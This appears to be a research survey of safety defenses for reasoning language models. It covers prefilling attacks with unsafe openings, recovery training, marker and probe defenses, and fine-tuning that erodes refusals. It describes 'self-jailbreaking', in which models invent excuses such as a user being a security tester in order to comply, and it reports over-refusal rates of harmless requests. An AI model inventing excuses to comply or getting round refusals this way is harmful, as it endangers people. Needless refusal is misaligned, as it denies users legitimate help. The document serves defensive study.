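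On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 62.3% to 7.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 70.9% to 15.8% in Qwen3-1.7B. In the smaller model, combining the two rewards worked best. The rate was 22.3% with only the reward for the answer and 34.4% with only the reward for the analysis. At the end of training, the judge still rated 76% of the smaller model's analyses as too shallow, so much of the improvement came without the match between analysis and risk that the method aims for. These tests changed only the request, so they don't show what happens when someone else writes the first paragraph.

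Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reward the trace as a whole. For a harmful request, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{assess}} + \alpha_1 R_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{consistent}} + \alpha_3 R_{\text{useful}}$$

The terms measure whether the trace assesses the request's safety, whether the trace and answer are free of harmful content, whether the trace and answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe advice along with the refusal. A language model grades each term, and each has a default weight of 1.

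This reward may explain why the method's KL curve stays high throughout the trace on safety data. Any sentence in the trace can lower the reward, so what Young calls the harm horizon comes only at the end. Sun and colleagues also discard requests that the model already handles well, so the remaining training data contains informative mistakes.

The method greatly improved the model's reasoning. On a benchmark that scores reasoning and answers separately, the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, rose from 38.0% to 73.0% for reasoning but only from 94.6% to 98.8% for safe answers. However, the model writes its own opening in the main safety tests, so they don't measure how well it recovers from an unsafe one.

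The distilled Qwen 7B model scored highest on safety when its training left out harmless requests that look dangerous. However, this version wrongly refused an average of 47.7% of the requests in three over-refusal tests, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Adding such requests to the training lowered this rate to 22.3%, but average safety on two benchmarks fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

### Reading the safety signal again

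Recovery training with RECAP reached near-perfect scores on prefilled traces within a few hundred updates, which seems fast if the model had to learn what counts as harmful. It may already have known this and only needed to learn to act on it.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025) provides evidence for this from a defense that doesn't change the model's weights. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, with a few special tokens marking the start of the model's turn. During safety training, refusals come right after these tokens. The defense inserts the same tokens in the middle of an answer, as if a new turn were beginning, and uses them to check whether the answer so far is harmful.

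The simpler version lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the inserted marker, on a separate copy of the text. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system stops the original answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer. The other version applies a linear probe to the model's activations at the inserted marker, without generating extra tokens, and stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

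The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, taking a reading every 25 tokens. Across many models, probes on the inserted marker classified more than 99.5% of held-out readings correctly. Probes on the last token of the answer did consistently worse. The information was in the model either way, but the marker made it much easier to read.

The researchers then supplied long harmful answers and measured how often each defense stopped them. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens.

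| Defense | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Training on recovery examples | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Inserted marker, model writes a refusal | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Inserted marker, probe | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Separate safety classifier (IBM's Granite Guardian) | 99.6% | 95.6% |

Qi and colleagues' recovery examples contained at most 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and the protection they gave weakened when the harmful text was much longer. The probe stayed near 100% in all the open models tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, although its training data only went up to 500. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests.

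The probe's success is limited evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't use, because 500 tokens of a harmful answer are easy to recognize, as the separate classifier's results show. The version that writes a refusal is more convincing because it involves no training. The same model that almost never stopped on its own usually refused once the marker reappeared. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, but more than 95% of the time with the marker inserted, even after 500 tokens.

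The distilled Qwen 7B model was an exception. Its probe worked almost perfectly, but it wrote refusals after the marker much less reliably. Like the models Yin and colleagues studied, it seems to detect harm without tending to refuse. RECAP's training may help such a model mainly by connecting detection to refusal.

The fine-tuning experiments showed even more clearly that a model can lose the ability to turn back from a harmful answer while keeping most of the information it needs to do so. When started with 100 tokens of a harmful answer, the Gemma model trained on recovery examples refused 90% of the time before fine-tuning, but only 10% of the time after fifty updates on ordinary, harmless instructions. On the standard Gemma model, the probe still caught more than 99% of harmful cases after 1,000 such updates, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful data.

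The inserted marker makes the model judge the answer as though it were at the start of a reply, where its safety training is strongest. The defense therefore uses shallow alignment repeatedly to help the model recover from an unsafe start, with more evidence each time. This requires an operator who controls the software around the model, since anyone running the weights themselves can leave the marker out. RECAP tries to train a similar habit of rechecking into the weights, so the model needs no outside prompt, but later training might remove the habit.

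## Comparisons and stress tests across models and methods

Most results for these training methods come from the groups that designed them, and each group chose its own models and tests. Ri and colleagues, who also trained the first-token probes, compared nine defenses on the same four models with the same requests.

### Nine defenses on four models

Three of the defenses add text to the reasoning trace without changing the model's weights. The untrained variant of SAFEPATH starts the trace with the safety phrase. PSR prompts the model every 32 tokens to judge whether its text so far is harmful. If the model answers yes, PSR discards those tokens and samples new ones. SafeRemind inserts a question about possible harm when the model's confidence in its next words suddenly rises, which may mean that it is about to commit to a decision.

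The other six defenses train the model. STAR-1, SafeKey and R1-ACT use supervised fine-tuning on prepared safety traces, while ThinkSafe uses traces the model wrote itself. STAIR adds training on pairs of better and worse responses, and RAPO adds reinforcement learning.

The tests used the same 2,500 harmful requests as the probe experiment and 2,885 of its harmless ones. The table gives the attack success rate and then the over-refusal rate, in percent, for three of the models.

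| Defense | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| SAFEPATH, untrained | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
| PSR | 86.9 / 6.1 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 29.8 / 42.7 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8 / 11.0 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 21.3 / 49.2 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
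| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

No defense lowered both attack success and over-refusal on any of the four models. ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 56 percentage points, but the model then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, SAFEPATH's phrase lowered attack success from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%.

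Ri and colleagues conclude that the defenses mostly make models more or less willing to refuse, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A rough calculation largely supports this. It assumes that a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. Qwen3-8B's original rates determine the distance between the curves. Lowering the threshold until the model refused 44.6% of harmless requests, as it did with ThinkSafe, would reduce attack success to about 38%, but ThinkSafe reduced it to 30.9%. For SAFEPATH's phrase on Olmo, the same calculation predicts about 41%, but the measured rate was 30.7%. Both defenses therefore seem to have slightly improved the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests, although their main effect was to move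 the threshold.

Some combinations of model and method were harmful. With SAFEPATH's phrase, Phi-4-Reasoning refused 68% of the harmful requests and 72% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmful requests are disguised and the harmless ones look dangerous, so a model that judges by appearances can get both wrong.

STAR-1 nearly tripled GPT-OSS-20B's attack success rate, even though it trains only on safety examples. OpenAI had already taught this model to reason about safety rules, and fine-tuning on traces from another source may have overwritten some of that training. Ri and colleagues also used each method's original training settings on all four models, so some failures may come from unsuitable settings rather than the method itself. They had to adapt RAPO to the output formats of Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, the two models on which it did badly. On Olmo, RAPO lowered attack success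 to 17.7%, the lowest rate they highlight. However, it had trained on 300 requests from the training set of WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied 2,000 of the harmful test requests.

### Fewer changes of stance

Ri and colleagues also repeated their test of whether changes of stance in a trace affect the answer. With SAFEPATH's phrase, the average number of switches between refusing and complying in Olmo's traces fell from 1.43 to 0.56, and the number with a significant effect on the answer fell from 0.19 to 0.03. Across the three defenses that add text, 22 of 24 such counts fell, by up to 95% in Phi-4-Reasoning.

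Ri and colleagues interpret the drop in reversals as a loss of deliberation that was already scarce. Fewer reversals are a problem only when the model's first judgment is wrong, and over-refusal usually rose at the same time. On Olmo it more than doubled, so the model had more wrong judgments to correct but corrected itself less often.

The effects of the training methods depended on whether the model wrote its own training traces. With on-policy methods (ThinkSafe and STAIR), where it did, the first-token probe still predicted the outcome well, and the models made fewer changes of stance, including fewer that affected the answer. With off-policy methods (STAR-1 and SafeKey), which use traces from elsewhere, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.11. The models also made fewer changes of stance overall, but the number that affected the answer stayed about the same.

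Off-policy training therefore made the outcome harder to predict at the start, as one might expect if the model had begun to decide later. It didn't make deliberation more effective or improve the balance between the two error rates. Each group included only two methods, so other differences between the methods could also explain the contrast.

### Why the methods' own papers look better

Defenses look better in their designers' own results partly because the designers use easier tests. Without any defense, Qwen3-8B complied with 30% of the requests in StrongReject and 91% of the adversarial requests in Fortress. Refusals of harmless requests also varied widely between tests. GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of the harmless requests in XSTest but 58.1% in the hard part of OR-Bench. A method that causes few needless refusals on XSTest can therefore still cause many on other tests.

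Over-refusal also received little attention in the design of some methods, including SAFEPATH and PreSafe. When *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested STAR-1 on the distilled Qwen 7B model, XSTest refusals rose from 1.6% to 36.4%.

Ri and colleagues' test sets have the opposite bias, because the researchers chose requests that models tend to get wrong. The over-refusal rates they report are therefore far higher than ordinary users would encounter. They also left out several relevant methods, including PreSafe, RECAP and the trained version of SAFEPATH.

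RECAP is the most important omission because Peng and colleagues reported that it improved safety without making models less helpful. Zhou and colleagues tested it independently, comparing it with their own method, SARA. In the distilled Qwen 14B model, RECAP raised the share of safe answers to ordinary harmful requests from 64.0% to 96.6%, and the helpfulness score on OR-Bench from 97.8 to 99.6. SAFEPATH, trained on the same requests, lowered the OR-Bench score to 66.1. In the distilled Qwen3 8B model, RECAP left the OR-Bench score almost unchanged, raised the XSTest score from 66.5 to 76.0, and lowered the score on Fortress's harmless requests from 95.2 to 92.0.

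So the trade-off that Ri and colleagues found may not apply to recovery training, at least in distilled models with plenty of room for improvement. However, when an attack specifically targeted the safety reasoning of models trained with RECAP, only 50% of the 8B model's answers and 56% of the 14B model's were safe.

### Thinking with and without pressure

A defense also has to work when someone interferes with the model's output. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models with their reasoning traces turned on and off, both on plain requests and under attack.

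Without interference, thinking tended to make the models less safe. On SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests, four models gave unsafe responses 16.3% of the time with thinking on and 9.3% with it off. Much of this difference comes from the scoring, which counts a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer contains harmful content. The rate with thinking on was 10.8% for answers alone.

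Prefilling an unsafe opening reversed the comparison between thinking on and thinking off. Averaged over the models and five datasets, unsafe openings raised the attack success rate by 41.4 percentage points with thinking off and 34.6 with it on. With the more forceful of two kinds of opening, the rate was 5.8 points lower with thinking on than off. The averages for thinking on and off include some models with only one mode, but most of the ten models that can switch modes showed the same pattern.

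This is compatible with Ri and colleagues' finding that later thinking rarely changes the outcome, because they studied traces without interference. Both studies also found that thinking made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more harmful requests and Qwen3 models refuse fewer.

Part of the benefit may come from the model having more left to write after the supplied text. With thinking on, the supplied text began the trace, so the model could still reconsider before answering, whereas with thinking off, the text began the answer itself. The comparison therefore shows that a trace gives a model a chance to recover, but it does not show that the model would recover if the supplied text continued into the answer.

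### When the trace and the answer disagree

A model can give a safe answer after unsafe reasoning. Zhou and colleagues use the term "deceptive safety alignment" for outputs in which either the reasoning trace or the answer is safe, but not both. They count a trace as safe if the model recognizes the harm and acts on it in at least one sentence, or if a safety classifier finds nothing harmful in the whole trace. The classifier judges the answer separately.

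The table shows their results on StrongReject, first for ordinary requests and then with prefilled traces. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Traces that act on the harm | Safe answers | Trace and answer disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 8B | 89.1 → 52.1 | 99.4 → 97.4 | 5.8 → 37.4 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 49.8 → 39.3 | 53.0 → 50.2 | 23.6 → 28.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen3 8B | 90.7 → 53.4 | 99.4 → 87.9 | 2.6 → 33.2 |
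| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 65.8 → 32.9 | 61.0 → 53.7 | 26.2 → 25.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 → 97.8 | 100 → 98.7 | 0.0 → 1.6 |

Prefilling damaged the traces much more than the answers. Gemma recognized the harm and acted on it in only about half of its prefilled traces, but nearly all its answers were still safe. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, as its traces and answers hardly changed.

The word "deceptive" suggests an intention that these measurements can't establish. The metric counts a safe answer after an unsafe trace as a failure, even though recovering at the last moment is better than not recovering. Counting it as a failure is reasonable if users can read the trace, because a harmful plan there may be as useful as one in the answer. The metric also matters to anyone who monitors traces for signs of trouble.

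Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to training that rewards only the final answer. As evidence, they report that the models' activations on harmful and harmless requests differed more just before the answer than just before the trace. This fits their explanation, but a simpler one is that the model has processed an entire trace by the time the answer starts, and traces for harmful and harmless requests contain different text.

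Their training results are more direct evidence. Under prefilling, SARA, which also rewards the trace, produced more traces that acted on the harm than RECAP did, even without bad openings in its training. The difference was 11 percentage points in the 8B model and 23 in the 14B model. Adding bad openings to SARA's training made the models more robust to prefilling but somewhat worse on ordinary requests. Peng and colleagues saw a similar decline when RECAP used a bad opening for every harmful request in training.

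### Harmless training, invented excuses

Prefilling is a deliberate attack, but a developer can also damage a model's safety by accident. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, a paper published at ICLR, studied models that had learned to reason from math, science or programming examples. The models they started from had safety training and gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongReject's requests. After the reasoning training, the rates were between 60% and 95%. (The judge was strict, with a threshold of 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.)

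These models often generate reasons to comply with harmful requests. When asked how to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, one model identifies this as a serious crime in its trace. It then raises the possibility that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defenses, which the user never suggested, and gives a plan. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of successful attacks, depending on the model.

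The excuses didn't come directly from the training data. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 examples used to train the s1.1 models and didn't find phrases common in the excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". The behavior appeared in models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, they correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in their traces. When asked directly, the three reasoning models tested this way classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

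To test how excuses affect s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach measured how strongly its activations pointed in two directions, one associated with compliance and the other with perceiving harm. An excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm score by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse, both scores barely changed. Pushing the activations back toward perceived harm after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

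This shows that excuses change the model's internal state, but it doesn't show how often they change the answer. Some excuses may only accompany a decision the model has already made, like most of the changes of stance that Ri and colleagues tested.

### Would an earlier judgment hold?

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to make a safety judgment before it reasons and then given it harmless reasoning training. Such an experiment would directly test what might seem an obvious remedy for models whose reasoning leads them to abandon a refusal.

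Some evidence suggests that an early judgment would help. Yong and Bach point out that models forced not to think are much safer, since they can't generate justifications for complying. Chen and colleagues' distilled models were also much safer with thinking off, so reasoning training hadn't erased their ability to refuse immediately. PreSafe's direct refusals use that ability and skip the reasoning trace, where a refusal could be undone.

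Other evidence suggests that the early judgment would weaken too. Yong and Bach measured a strongly positive compliance score for s1.1-7B at the last token of the request, before any reasoning, while the model it was trained from had a strongly negative score. The reasoning training had therefore changed the model's state before it began reasoning, as well as what it did in the trace. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data weakened its refusals.

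The ability to recover may be no more durable, since the Gemma model trained on recovery examples lost most of that ability after fifty harmless updates. A fair test would fine-tune models trained with SAFEPATH, PreSafe and RECAP on the same 1,000 math and science examples, then measure their safety with and without a forced opening.

Adding a small amount of safety data to the reasoning training seems to prevent most of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on its usual 1,000 examples plus 50 examples of safety reasoning from STAR-1. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe outputs still contained an excuse, so it had learned to recover and refuse after making excuses more than to avoid making them. A model that refused early wouldn't need to recover in this way.

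Such a quick repair suggests that reasoning training leaves much of the original safety training in place. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) argues that reasoning training masks safe behavior instead of deleting it. In its experiments, a light form of fine-tuning reduced four reasoning models' harmful answers to nearly zero on two benchmarks. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that, in chat models, harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that leads to refusal. This would explain why alignment is easy both to break and to restore.

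### Where refusal sits inside a model

Later training or tampering might disable refusal more easily if it depends on only a few of a model's components. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked whether the training method affects this. They trained three base models to refuse, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that reason about safety first, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and then the over-refusal rate on XSTest, in percent.

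| Model | Base model | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 / 6.0 | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1 / 0.4 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 / 17.2 | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

Adding reasoning to the examples reduced over-refusal in all three models and left attack success about the same or lower. In Gemma, it produced a sizable gain in safety with almost no needless refusals. This is a partial exception to the trade-off that Ri and colleagues describe, but the refusals were measured on XSTest, which is easier than the harmless requests they used. ORPO gave the best protection but made Gemma refuse nearly a third of the harmless requests.

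To locate refusal, Nguyen and colleagues measured the strength of a refusal signal in each layer. They then swapped activations between runs on harmful and harmless requests to find which components affected refusal. With reasoning examples, the signal in Llama and Qwen rose gradually from layer to layer, while with the other two methods it peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

A signal can be spread over many layers without many components contributing to it. In the Llama model trained with reasoning, one block in the final layer had by far the largest effect. ORPO spread the effect over several blocks in Llama, and in Gemma both ORPO and ordinary fine-tuning spread it evenly over all the components tested. Whether reasoning or preference training spreads refusal out therefore depends on the model and the measure.

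Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method they tested combines three desirable properties: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that can be adjusted without harming other abilities, and behavior that small edits can correct. For example, pushing activations toward refusal worked fairly well in Gemma but destroyed Llama's ability to answer general knowledge questions.

These results concern a different kind of depth from the one Qi and colleagues define. A component in the last layer runs at every token, so a model whose refusal depends on one such component could still refuse late in an answer. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test prefilling or further fine-tuning, so it's unknown whether spreading refusal over more components would help it withstand either. Their method is also somewhat noisy. When they ran one model twice under the same conditions, 7% of the harmless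 requests changed from refused to answered.

### Who can still prefill a commercial model

How much recovery matters in practice depends partly on who can write the start of a model's output. In January 2026, Li and colleagues listed Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral as services that let customers do this.

Anthropic has since closed this route in its newer models. Before that, customers could prefill only with extended thinking turned off, so they could write the start of an answer but not of a reasoning trace, according to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*. The block on Claude 4.6 and later models also applies through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to a changelog from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

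DeepSeek still offered the feature in September 2026 as a separate beta service, according to software documentation on pkg.go.dev (2026). Google, Alibaba and Mistral may have changed their rules since January. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral also publish the weights of many of their models, and such rules cannot protect published weights.
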